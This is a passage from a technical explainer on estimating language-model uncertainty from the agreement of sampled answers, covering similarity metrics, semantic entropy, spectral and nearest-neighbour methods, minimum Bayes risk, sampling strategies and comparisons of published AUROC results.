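Both formulas include each answer's similarity with itself. These self-comparisons make up a third of the matrix entries with three samples and 5% with 20. They make questions with fewer samples look more certain, but they don't affect the ranking of questions if every question has the same number of samples. The worked averages below leave them out.

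Two other averages give more weight to low scores. For an answer with similarities s₁ to sₙ to the other n samples:

- geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The table treats the six bridge answers as samples from one model and averages each answer's Jaccard similarity to the other five.

| | Answer | Mark | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
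|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bridge was opened in 1932 | right | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| B | The bridge was opened in 1923 | wrong | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| C | The bridge was not opened in 1932 | wrong | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| D | It first carried traffic in 1932 | right | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| E | 1932 | right | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| F | In 1932 the bridge was opened | right | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

B and E have no words in common, and that single zero similarity makes the geometric and harmonic means zero for both. B should score low, but E is correct. Software can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the ranking may then depend on that number. Replacing zero with 0.01 gives B a geometric mean of 0.20, above D's 0.16, while replacing it with 0.001 gives B 0.12, below D's.

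### When the average misleads

Suppose a model gives the answers A, D and E to one question, and A, B and C to another. A, D and E all say 1932, while A, B and C make conflicting or at least different claims. The mean Jaccard similarity is 0.18 for A, D and E and 0.73 for A, B and C, and the mean ROUGE-L scores are 0.30 and 0.84. Both metrics therefore rate the wrong set as more consistent. A system that answers only when its samples have high average similarity would reject the question it got right three times and accept the one it got wrong twice.

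Jaccard and ROUGE-1 can rank questions differently after averaging, even though they rank single pairs alike when no text repeats a word. In the earlier example, a tie on Jaccard became a difference on ROUGE-1. The order can also reverse, as with three samples for each of these two questions:

- **Question X:** "1932", "1932" and "1923"
- **Question Y:** "It opened in spring 1932", "It opened during late 1923" and "It opened around May 1930"

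Two of the answers to X are identical and the third shares no words with them, so the pairwise scores are 1, 0 and 0 on both Jaccard and ROUGE-1, and the mean is 0.33. The answers to Y have five words each, and every pair shares only "it" and "opened", so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 on Jaccard and 4/10 = 0.40 on ROUGE-1. The model therefore looks more certain about X by Jaccard but about Y by ROUGE-1.

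For samples without repeated words, ROUGE-1 = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. This formula leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged but raises those in between, such as 0.25 to 0.40, so switching to ROUGE-1 raises the average for a question whose pairs all have middling scores but not for one whose pairs score only 0 or 1. Any increasing formula keeps individual pairs in order, but only a linear one is certain to keep averages in order. An AUROC computed from averaged scores can therefore differ between Jaccard and ROUGE-1, even on these samples.

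### Counting the meanings

Another approach is to estimate how many different answers the samples contain. Lin and colleagues do this with the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points in a graph are connected. If W is the similarity matrix, I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and D is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, then

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

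In the last term, each similarity sᵢⱼ is divided by the square root of the product of the degrees of i and j. The uncertainty score uses the eigenvalues of L, written λ₁ to λₘ, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain vectors without turning them:

uncertainty = max(0, 1 − λ₁) + max(0, 1 − λ₂) + … + max(0, 1 − λₘ)

If every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the samples fall into separate groups, L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group and the rest are 1, so the sum equals the number of groups. With graded similarities, the sum is usually not a whole number. In Lin and colleagues' examples, which use entailment probabilities, ten answers to a question about Pink Floyd scored slightly above 2, and ten answers about the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death scored almost 6.

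When the diagonal entries are 1 and no eigenvalue exceeds 1, as in the examples here, the sum simplifies to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₘ, where dᵢ is the degree of answer i, including its similarity to itself. Each answer contributes one divided by the number of answers like it, counting itself. For question X, this gives 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2 meanings. With Jaccard, the correct answers A, D and E count as 2.2 meanings and the conflicting answers A, B and C as only 1.2, so this method cannot correct the metric's mistakes.

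**Eccentricity** uses the eigenvectors of L, the vectors that L only rescales. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each answer a set of coordinates that places similar answers close together. Confidence in an answer falls with its distance from the average position. The uncertainty about the question is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. If four of five samples are identical and the fifth has nothing in common with them, the four each lie 0.22 from the average and the fifth lies 0.89.

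*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2026) keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.9. Keeping a fixed number worked badly in the paper's tests, because the number of useful eigenvectors varies between questions.

The next table shows how a question's scores change with the way its 20 samples split into groups of identical answers, if identical answers have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. The last column is the entropy of the groups, explained below.

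| Samples | 1 − mean | Eigenvalue sum | Eccentricity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 identical | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 identical, 1 different | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 of one answer, 10 of another | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 20 different | 0.95 | 20 | 4.36 | 3.00 |

The eigenvalue sum and eccentricity depend only on the number of groups in these cases, so they give the same value whether one answer differs from the rest or the answers split evenly between two groups. The mean and the entropy give different values. Real similarities are rarely so clear-cut. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity metric generally mattered more than the choice among the mean, the eigenvalue sum and eccentricity.

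### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to handle answers that say the same thing in different words. It replaces the graded similarity matrix with a yes-or-no decision for each pair.

1. Draw several samples.
2. Use an NLI classifier to put two samples in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Add up the model's probabilities for the samples in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
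4. Calculate the entropy of the group probabilities p₁ to pₖ:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

The entropy is 0 when all samples fall into one group and rises as they spread more evenly over more groups. Step 3 needs the model's token probabilities. A later version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group instead. If a classifier grouped the six bridge answers perfectly, A, D, E and F would form one group and B and C a group each. The shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is 0.87 with natural logarithms. It is 0 for A, D and E alone and 1.10 for A, B and C, so these two sets are now in the right order.

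In practice, the grouping is less reliable. Lin and colleagues group two samples if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. A pair with probabilities of 0.15 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.80 for neutral in each direction would pass, although the classifier's most probable label is that the two texts are unrelated. The method also assumes that if the first sample matches the second and the second matches the third, then the first matches the third. This is not always true of a classifier's predictions, so two samples can share a group even though a direct comparison would separate them.

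Longer answers cause a different problem because they contain more details that can differ, so they can split into more groups. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 4.1 words across five question-answering datasets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B. On one of the datasets, the rank correlation between answer length and number of groups was 0.83. If each of ten samples forms its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always log 10, or 2.30, whether the answers differ in one detail or have nothing in common.

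### Nearest-neighbour entropy

Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the grouping and using the similarities directly. Their semantic nearest-neighbour entropy (SNNE) for n samples is

SNNE = −(1/n) × [log(e^(s₁₁/τ) + … + e^(s₁ₙ/τ)) + … + log(e^(sₙ₁/τ) + … + e^(sₙₙ/τ))]

The score has one logarithm for each sample, and the sum inside it covers that sample's similarities to all n samples, including itself. A higher score means more uncertainty, though the scores are usually negative. The exponential gives a sample's closest neighbours more weight than distant ones, which makes the score less sensitive to a single odd sample than a plain average is.

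Suppose a classifier puts each of three samples in its own group. Discrete semantic entropy is then 1.10, however similar the samples are. With the scale factor τ set to 1, SNNE is −1.55 if all the pairwise similarities are 0, −1.74 if they are 0.4, and −2.03 if they are 0.9. SNNE therefore gives a lower uncertainty for three long answers with nearly the same wording than for three unrelated ones.

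Nguyen and colleagues prove that discrete semantic entropy is a special case of SNNE. If e^(s/τ) is replaced by 1/n for two samples in the same group and by 0 otherwise, the sum inside each sample's logarithm becomes the share of samples in its group. Averaging the negative logarithms over all samples then gives the discrete entropy. With a suitable choice of terms, a version of SNNE that uses token probabilities also reproduces the original semantic entropy.

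The factor τ controls how much the nearest neighbours dominate. When τ is large, the score behaves like an average similarity. When τ is very small, each sample's similarity with itself outweighs everything except near-duplicates. At τ = 0.1, SNNE is −10.000 when the similarities between different samples are 0, −10.005 when they are 0.4 and −10.55 when they are 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues found little difference in performance for values from 0.1 to 100, and use 1 by default. At τ = 1, the exponentials range only from 1 to 2.7, so the score is closer to an average than its name suggests.

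Graded similarities also carry the metric's errors into the uncertainty estimate. Nguyen and colleagues use ROUGE-L by default. With ROUGE-L and τ = 1, SNNE is −2.00 for the conflicting answers A, B and C and −1.69 for A, D and E, so the conflicting answers again look more certain. A reliable classifier would avoid this mistake but lose the differences of degree that help with long answers.

### The metric as a loss function

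With so many ways to combine similarities, it would help to have a reason for choosing one. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, take one from decision theory. Suppose a system must give an answer and pays a penalty, or loss, that depends on how the answer differs from the correct one. The system doesn't know the correct answer, so it treats each sample as a possible one. The expected loss, or risk, of an answer y is then

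risk(y) = [loss(y, sample 1) + … + loss(y, sample m)] / m

The best answer is the one with the lowest risk, and Wang and Holmes use that risk as the measure of uncertainty. The approach is called minimum Bayes risk, and machine translation researchers had long used it to choose among translations. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) motivates the approach by pointing out that the most probable text is not always the most useful.

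Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, set the loss to 1 minus the similarity. The risk of an answer is then 1 minus its average similarity to the samples, which is the row mean from the start of this section. Other familiar measures follow from other losses:

- If any difference from the correct text costs 1, the risk is 1 minus the probability of the exact answer.
- If the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared difference, the lowest risk is the variance.
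- If the system must state a probability for every possible meaning and pays the negative logarithm of the one it gave to the correct meaning, the lowest risk is semantic entropy.

The mean of the whole matrix corresponds to the risk of a system that answers with a random sample. If 19 of 20 samples agree, the most common answer has a risk of 0.05, while a random sample has an expected risk of 0.095 because it is sometimes the one that disagrees. Wang and Holmes conclude that the uncertainty measure should match the way the system picks its answer. A system that gives the greedy answer should therefore use the average similarity between that answer and the samples.

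In this reading, choosing a similarity metric means deciding which differences count as errors and how serious each error is. The table shows the loss for answering A, "The bridge was opened in 1932", when the correct answer is B, C or D.

| Loss | B: opened in 1923 | C: not opened in 1932 | D: first carried traffic in 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − Jaccard | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
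| 1 − ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Any difference in meaning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A loss based on Jaccard similarity penalizes a change of wording almost three times as much as the wrong year and more than five times as much as a reversed meaning. Anyone who averages Jaccard similarities to detect factual errors is in effect using this loss, though few people would choose it on purpose.

With an NLI classifier, two answers can count as alike either if the first entails the second or if they do not contradict each other. Lin and colleagues show the difference with ten answers to a question about why the plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, including "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Hardly any of the ten contradict one another, so the contradiction-based score showed low uncertainty, while the entailment-based score showed high uncertainty. The contradiction-based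 score counts unrelated answers as alike, which may suit a request for gift ideas but not a question with one answer.

Even a perfect test of shared meaning can be the wrong loss. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of an answer and knows many facts that support it, but mentions different ones each time. Few of its responses entail one another, so semantic entropy is high even though the answer never changes. Conversely, when the task is to rewrite a text in another style, two versions can mean the same while only one has the requested style, and a loss based only on meaning would treat them as equivalent.

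The risk calculation uses the samples in place of the correct answer, so it depends on the model's own probabilities. A model that always says 1923 has a risk of 0, even if 1923 is wrong. Wang and Holmes note that their measure may do worse than simpler ones if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Some methods therefore add information from outside the similarity matrix. Vashurin and colleagues multiply the risk of an answer by a second uncertainty score based on the model's token probabilities, such as −log p(answer). This helps when the samples agree only because there were few of them, but not when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability.

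*Uncovering Confident Failures* compares the similarity of answers within each model with the similarity of answers across several models of about the same scale. If one model always says 1923 and another always says 1932, the similarity is 1 within each model and 0 between them, and the gap shows that they disagree. The method fails if the models make the same mistake.

### How the samples are drawn

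The similarity matrix also depends on how the researcher drew the samples. In the earlier temperature example, the next word at temperature 1 was 1932 with a probability of 60%, 1923 with 30% and 1930 with 10%. The chance that two samples match is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.65 at temperature 0.5, 0.46 at temperature 1 and 0.37 at temperature 2. The model's knowledge is the same at each temperature, so a cutoff chosen at one is not valid at another. Nguyen and colleagues got worse results at temperatures 0.5 and 2 than at those in between.

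Weighting the samples can correct for the temperature. Fadeeva and colleagues give each sample drawn at temperature T a weight proportional to p^(1 − 1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the model draws each word in proportion to √p and the weight is also √p, so their product is p. For longer answers the correction is only approximate, because the temperature changes the probabilities at every token.

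The number of samples matters most when an answer is uncommon. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions. When the answer was two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more. The frequency of repeats shows how probable an answer is, but repeats leave fewer samples for the alternatives.

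A small set of samples can miss an answer that the model is fairly likely to give. When Gemma 3 4B was asked how Kathleen Ferrier died, ten samples included "cancer" four times and "breast cancer" three times, but never "tuberculosis", although its probability was 15%. An answer with that probability has about a 19% chance of being absent from ten independent samples.

Fadeeva and colleagues propose beam search as an alternative. At each step, this method keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers, so it ends with a list of distinct answers and their probabilities. The risk of an answer then becomes a weighted average:

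risk(y) = w₁ × (1 − s(b₁, y)) + … + wₘ × (1 − s(bₘ, y))

Here b₁ to bₘ are the answers from beam search, and each weight w is an answer's probability divided by the total probability of all m answers. For the Ferrier question, the list included "tuberculosis", and the uncertainty of the model's greedy answer, "breasts cancer", rose from 0.33 to 0.53.

The weights are essential because beam search never returns the same text twice. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' illustrations, a model wrongly names Canberra as the capital of the Australian state of Victoria with a probability of 0.90. If any two different texts counted as completely dissimilar, a plain average over five different answers would put the agreement with Canberra at only 0.2, while the weighted average would give 0.9. The weighted average is the better estimate of the model's probabilities, but here it makes the wrong answer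 look more certain because both methods measure the model's confidence rather than correctness.

Beam search can still miss a lot because it ignores every answer outside its list. With ten samples, the typical error of ordinary sampling is at most 1/(2√10), or 0.158. The error of beam search is at most the total probability of the answers it leaves out, so its worst-case error is lower if its ten answers cover more than 84.2% of the probability. Ordinary sampling can still be more accurate on a particular question that meets this condition, although Fadeeva and colleagues treat the condition as a guarantee that beam search does better. If the ten answers cover 85% and all match the given answer in meaning, while the rest all differ from it, beam search is off by 0.15 and ordinary sampling typically by 0.11. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met the condition, but beam search still usually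 did better in the tests. Its advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. It also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Users who cannot change the temperature or see the probabilities can vary the prompt instead. Xia and colleagues list methods that paraphrase the question, insert meaningless characters such as extra line breaks, or change the system message (the developer's general instructions). The similarity matrix then also reflects how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording. This can expose an answer that the model repeats only for one phrasing, but a paraphrase that slightly changes the question will produce disagreement unrelated to the model's knowledge.

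## Which metric best separates correct answers from wrong ones?

An uncertainty estimate is useful if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and AUROC measures how often it does. A fair comparison of metrics changes only the metric and keeps the model, the samples, the grading and the method of combining scores the same. In the few studies that come close to this, NLI classifiers do modestly better on open questions, while word overlap does well when answers are short and have a fixed form. These studies graded answers in different ways, so their AUROCs can't be compared directly.

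### Early comparisons

Chen and Mueller introduced BSDetector in 2023, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Confidence Assessment*. BSDetector computes a confidence score with 70% of the weight on agreement between an answer and other samples, and 30% on the model's response when asked whether the answer is correct.

In Chen and Mueller's comparison of agreement metrics, Jaccard had a higher AUROC than embedding similarity on four datasets covering arithmetic, commonsense and trivia questions. An NLI classifier did better than Jaccard on TriviaQA (0.79 against 0.65) but worse on CommonsenseQA (0.73 against 0.86).

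The format of the questions probably explains the reversal. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, so two samples that choose the same option can match exactly, and a classifier trained on pairs of full sentences adds little and may introduce errors. Many TriviaQA answers are names, which word counts handle badly. Grading is also more reliable on multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, which have one expected option or number, than on trivia questions, where someone has to decide which variants of an answer to accept.

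Results from 2026 only partly support Lin and colleagues' 2023 finding that the choice of similarity metric matters more than the method of combining the scores.

### Three versions of the consistency hypothesis

Xiao and colleagues distinguish three versions of the consistency hypothesis, the assumption behind all these methods:

- **Sim-correct:** a correct sample is more similar to the other correct samples than a wrong sample is.
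- **Sim-separate:** correct samples are more similar to one another than wrong samples are to one another.
- **Sim-any:** a correct sample is more similar to all the other samples, right or wrong, than a wrong sample is.

Only sim-any is directly useful for estimating uncertainty, because it doesn't require knowing which samples are correct. It is also the easiest to violate. Suppose 10 of 30 samples give the right answer in identical words and the other 20 all give the same wrong answer, with a similarity of 0 between the two groups. Sim-correct holds, since a correct sample has an average similarity of 1 to the other correct ones and a wrong sample has 0. Sim-separate is a tie. Sim-any fails, because a correct sample matches only 9 of the other 29 samples and a wrong one matches 19.

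The test for each version has four steps:

1. Divide the questions at random into groups.
2. In each group, put the pairwise similarities of the correct samples in one set and those of the wrong samples in another.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the correct set has the higher average. The group passes if the p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large when there is no real difference, is below 0.05.
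4. Repeat with ten random divisions and average the share of groups that pass.

A single group of all the questions provides plenty of data but little information about individual questions. One group per question is closer to how people use uncertainty estimates, but may provide too little data for the test. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for the largest number of groups at which a fixed share of them still passed the test, and divided that number by the number of questions. A higher result means the metric needs fewer questions to show a difference. They set the required share at 80% in the text, but the heading of one results table gives 60%.

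With Jaccard, the average gap was positive for all three versions on all eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries, and it was largest for sim-correct.

### A smaller gap but a better test result

Xiao and colleagues compared four metrics on Natural Questions, a set of 3,610 questions that models must answer from memory. They used IBM's Granite model and graded the samples with ROUGE-L, which may favour the word-overlap metrics. The table shows the results for sim-any. The last row is one divided by the row above it.

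| | Jaccard | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Sentence-BERT cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between correct and wrong | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.171 |
| Largest number of groups / number of questions | 0.184 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.219 |
| Questions needed per group | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Sentence-BERT had the smallest gap but needed the fewest questions. This is possible because a t-test compares the gap with the spread of the scores:

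t = (mean of correct − mean of wrong) / √(variance of correct / n₁ + variance of wrong / n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores in the two sets, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose one metric has a gap of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.40, while another has a gap of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The gaps are 0.55 and 0.68 standard deviations, so the metric with the smaller gap passes the test with fewer scores. If the scores follow bell curves, that metric also has the higher AUROC, 0.68 against 0.65.

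A narrower scale alone would not produce this effect. Linearly rescaling the Jaccard scores to the range from 0.24 to 1 would reduce their gap from 0.225 to 0.171, the same as for cosine, but it would also reduce their standard deviation by the same 24%, leaving the test result unchanged. Relative to Jaccard, cosine must therefore reduce the standard deviation by a larger percentage than it reduces the gap.

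Partial credit likely helps embedding cosine separate correct answers from wrong ones. In plots by Xiao and colleagues, Jaccard scores on short-answer questions cluster near 1 for correct samples and near 0 for wrong ones. But two correct samples that use different names for the same person can score 0, far from the other correct samples. An encoder would usually give them a moderate score, which reduces the spread among correct samples.

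### Why the t-test overstates the evidence

The scores are not independent, which violates an assumption of the t-test. Each question has 30 samples, and comparing each sample with the other 29 gives 870 scores. A group of five questions gives 4,350 scores, which the test treats as separate observations although they come from 150 samples and only five questions.

Some scores appear in both sets. If 20 samples are correct and 10 are wrong, 200 pairs contain one of each, and each of these pairs contributes its score once for its correct member and once for its wrong member.

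Treating related scores as independent makes the p-values too low. In the extreme case, every group with a positive gap passes, however small the gap. If similarity had no relation to correctness, the gap would still be positive in about half the groups, so about half would pass instead of 5%. A requirement that 60% or 80% of the groups pass is then much less strict than it looks.

The problem affects all four metrics, but not necessarily equally. With five questions per group, the variation between questions matters most, but the test uses the variation among all 4,350 scores. It would be safer to calculate one gap per question and treat the questions as the observations.

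Xiao and colleagues also ran the test after averaging each sample's similarities, which leaves 30 scores per question. Sentence-BERT again allowed the most groups, at 0.110 per question compared with 0.046 to 0.059 for the others. However, the Jaccard gap fell from 0.225 to 0.082. By the paper's definitions, the two gaps should be almost the same, because every sample has the same number of similarities and averaging them first doesn't change the overall average. The calculation must have differed from the written definition.

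On Spider, a set of database queries, Xiao and colleagues checked answers by running the queries, so these results do not depend on ROUGE labels. Sentence-BERT again had a smaller gap than the word-overlap metrics (0.08 against 0.14 to 0.15) and allowed slightly more groups. But with the geometric and harmonic means, its group result fell to 0.001 and 0.003, while the other three metrics scored between 0.29 and 0.37. A cosine can be zero or negative, and a single such score can ruin either mean.

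These tests don't show which metric ranks answers best, because Xiao and colleagues calculated AUROC for only one of the three metrics, Jaccard. Average Jaccard similarity had an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on Spider. In the same comparison, eccentricity, which Lin and colleagues had proposed, scored 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31. Values so far below 0.5 suggest that the study treated an uncertainty score as a confidence score. Reversing it would give 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, about as good as Jaccard on the two question-answering sets.

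### NLI against embeddings

The clearest recent comparison of NLI and embeddings is *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Wang and Zhang tested two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a text).

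Each model gave one answer at temperature 0.1 and five samples at temperature 1. GPT-5.1 marked the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference, so the metrics had no influence on the marks.

Two of the 24 methods are nearly the same apart from the metric. One averages the cosine similarity between samples, and the other averages the probability that the samples entail each other. The table gives their AUROC, averaged over the four models.

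| Dataset | Average cosine | Average NLI entailment |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.783 |
| HotpotQA | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| CoQA | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| All three | 0.765 | 0.782 |

NLI was ahead in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Wang and Zhang attribute its lead to the fact that embeddings can miss disagreements over a name, date or amount.

NLI's lead is consistent but small, and individual results are noisy. One of the two exceptions was GPT-5-mini on CoQA, where cosine beat NLI by 0.763 to 0.717. GPT-5-mini answers about 95% of those questions correctly, so the comparison includes only roughly 25 wrong answers. With so few, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05 by a standard approximation, which is about as large as the difference between the two methods. The other exception, DeepSeek on TriviaQA, had around 60 wrong answers.

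How the scores were combined mattered as much as the choice of metric. With the same NLI classifier, AUROC was 0.761 for semantic entropy, 0.772 for eccentricity, 0.776 for the eigenvalue sum and 0.782 for the plain average. Semantic entropy did slightly worse than averaged cosine, even though it uses NLI.

The small number of samples may be one reason. Five samples can split into only seven combinations of group sizes (five together, four and one, three and two, and so on), so semantic entropy can take only seven values. Many right and wrong answers therefore tie, which rarely happens with an average of probabilities.

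The best similarity-based method had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.825 for a method that also used the model's stated confidence. That method asked the model five times to list possible answers with a probability for each, then averaged the results. A single request scored 0.771, slightly more than the average cosine of five samples. A model that overstates its confidence can still rank its answers well if it overstates less on the ones it gets right.

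### Word overlap against NLI

Wang and Zhang did not test Jaccard or ROUGE. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, did include them, but not sentence-embedding cosine. They drew ten samples per prompt from Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models and tested 46 uncertainty estimates on four tasks:

- **Short answers:** questions about facts in Wikipedia. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters compared each answer with a reference.
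- **Long text:** answers of several paragraphs. The same judge checked each claim against passages from Wikipedia.
- **Faithfulness:** summaries and other texts based on a document. Human annotators marked any statement that the document did not support.
- **Refusal:** questions about things that do not exist. The Llama judge counted a response as correct if the model declined to answer as if they did.

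The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. "Non-contradiction" is one minus the probability that two samples contradict each other. The last row uses the number of tokens in the answer as the uncertainty score and ignores the samples.

| Metric | Combined by | Short answers | Long text | Faithfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | average | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
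| BLEU | average | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| NLI entailment | average | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLI non-contradiction | average | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Jaccard | eccentricity | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| NLI entailment | eccentricity | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| NLI non-contradiction | eccentricity | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Answer length | – | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

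On short answers, NLI entailment beat ROUGE-L by 0.08 when both used the average, and it beat Jaccard by 0.06 when both used eccentricity. The word-overlap metrics were still much better than guessing.

On long text, non-contradiction did best, scoring 0.64 or 0.65 with all three ways of combining the scores. Jaccard varied more between methods, scoring 0.49 with eccentricity and 0.58 with the eigenvalue sum. Entailment may do worse than non-contradiction because one long answer usually mentions a detail that the other leaves out, so entailment fails in one direction even when every statement is true.

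The definition of a wrong long answer also limits what any similarity metric can achieve, because agreement between samples doesn't measure how much an answer says. Agnimo and colleagues calculated an F1 score from precision, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supported, and recall, which reaches its maximum at 32 supported claims. They counted an answer as wrong if its F1 was below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all true, has a precision of 1, a recall of 10/32 and an F1 of 0.48, so it counts as an error.

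Similarity worked poorly on the other two tasks. Most values for faithfulness are below 0.5, which means prompts with more similar samples tended to have more unsupported statements. Answer length predicted unsupported statements much better, probably because a longer answer has more chances to include something the document does not support. For one Llama model, the share of responses with an unsupported statement rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. On refusal, ROUGE-L scored 0.33, which means the samples tended to be more alike when the model accepted the false premise, so someone relying on agreement would trust the model more when it was making things up.

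The models also got only 7% to 14% of the short answers right, not counting refusals and answers that the judge couldn't verify. The AUROC for the smaller Llama model depends on 130 correct answers. Agnimo and colleagues chose these older models because human annotators had already marked their responses for the faithfulness task. Newer models make fewer errors and may make different kinds, so the size of the gaps could change.

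A method's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how often two rankings put a pair of methods in the same order. For the same model, τ between tasks averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. Rankings agreed more across models on the same task, with a τ of 0.66 on short answers and 0.71 on long text.

### A cosine trained to compare answers

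General sentence encoders and NLI classifiers were not built to decide whether two texts give the same answer to a question. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this is the main weakness of current methods. They call two texts factually equivalent if they give the same answer. For a question about France's capital, "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent, but "The capital of France is Madrid" is not equivalent to either.

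In tests of the existing tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs, a sentence encoder gave an average cosine of 0.91 to a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed, although the two contradicted each other. NLI instead gave low scores to answers that agreed. Pairs of correct answers with very different lengths averaged only 0.29, and correct sentences paired with the bare reference answer averaged 0.27. In the bridge example, the classifier would tend to treat "1932" and "The bridge was opened in 1932" as different answers.

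Hoche and colleagues trained a new encoder to avoid both errors. They drew several answers to each question from a Llama model and had a Qwen model mark them right or wrong. Each training example contained two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question. The encoder read the question together with each answer, and the training minimized

loss = max(0, cos(right₁, wrong) − cos(right₁, right₂) + 0.2)

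Suppose the right answers are A ("The bridge was opened in 1932") and D ("It first carried traffic in 1932"), and the wrong one is B ("The bridge was opened in 1923"). If the cosine is 0.95 between A and B and 0.70 between A and D, the loss is 0.95 − 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.45. The loss is 0 only when the cosine between A and D is at least 0.2 higher than the cosine between A and B. The encoder can't achieve this by recognizing the topic or counting shared words.

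The score is still a cosine between two embeddings, but the encoder's input now includes the question. When Hoche and colleagues left the question out, the average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742.

The encoder was tested with six models on six datasets, and three of the datasets ask questions about images. Another Llama model marked each model's greedy answer against the reference. The table shows the AUROC on the three text datasets. Kernel language entropy calculates an entropy directly from the graded similarities, without sorting the samples into groups. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are spread.

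| Method | Comparison | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | NLI | 0.674 | 0.577 | 0.488 |
| Semantic entropy | new encoder | 0.725 | 0.840 | 0.719 |
| Kernel language entropy | NLI | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.555 |
| Kernel language entropy | new encoder | 0.763 | 0.855 | 0.739 |
| Spectral entropy | general encoder | 0.707 | 0.785 | 0.554 |
| Spectral entropy | new encoder | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.741 |

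With graded scores, NLI and the general encoder performed about equally. NLI was slightly better on HotpotQA and clearly worse on TriviaQA, but these two rows also use different formulas. The new encoder improved all three methods on all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.26. Across all tests, including those with images, it raised AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons. It was also about 30 times faster than NLI.

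Semantic entropy with NLI did far worse here than in Wang and Zhang's study, where its average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.768. The two studies used different models, prompts, numbers of samples and NLI classifiers. Wang and Zhang's classifier was trained on several NLI datasets, while Hoche and colleagues describe the usual ones as trained on a single dataset of human-written sentences. A result for "NLI" therefore depends on the classifier, just as a cosine depends on the encoder.

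The first answer in every training example was correct, so the encoder could have lowered its loss partly by learning what plausible answers look like and placing them close together. Its scores would then partly reflect which answers are true, as well as whether the samples agree. Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder also groups identical wrong answers, which suggests that it does measure agreement. None of the test questions came from the training dataset.

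### Differences between tasks

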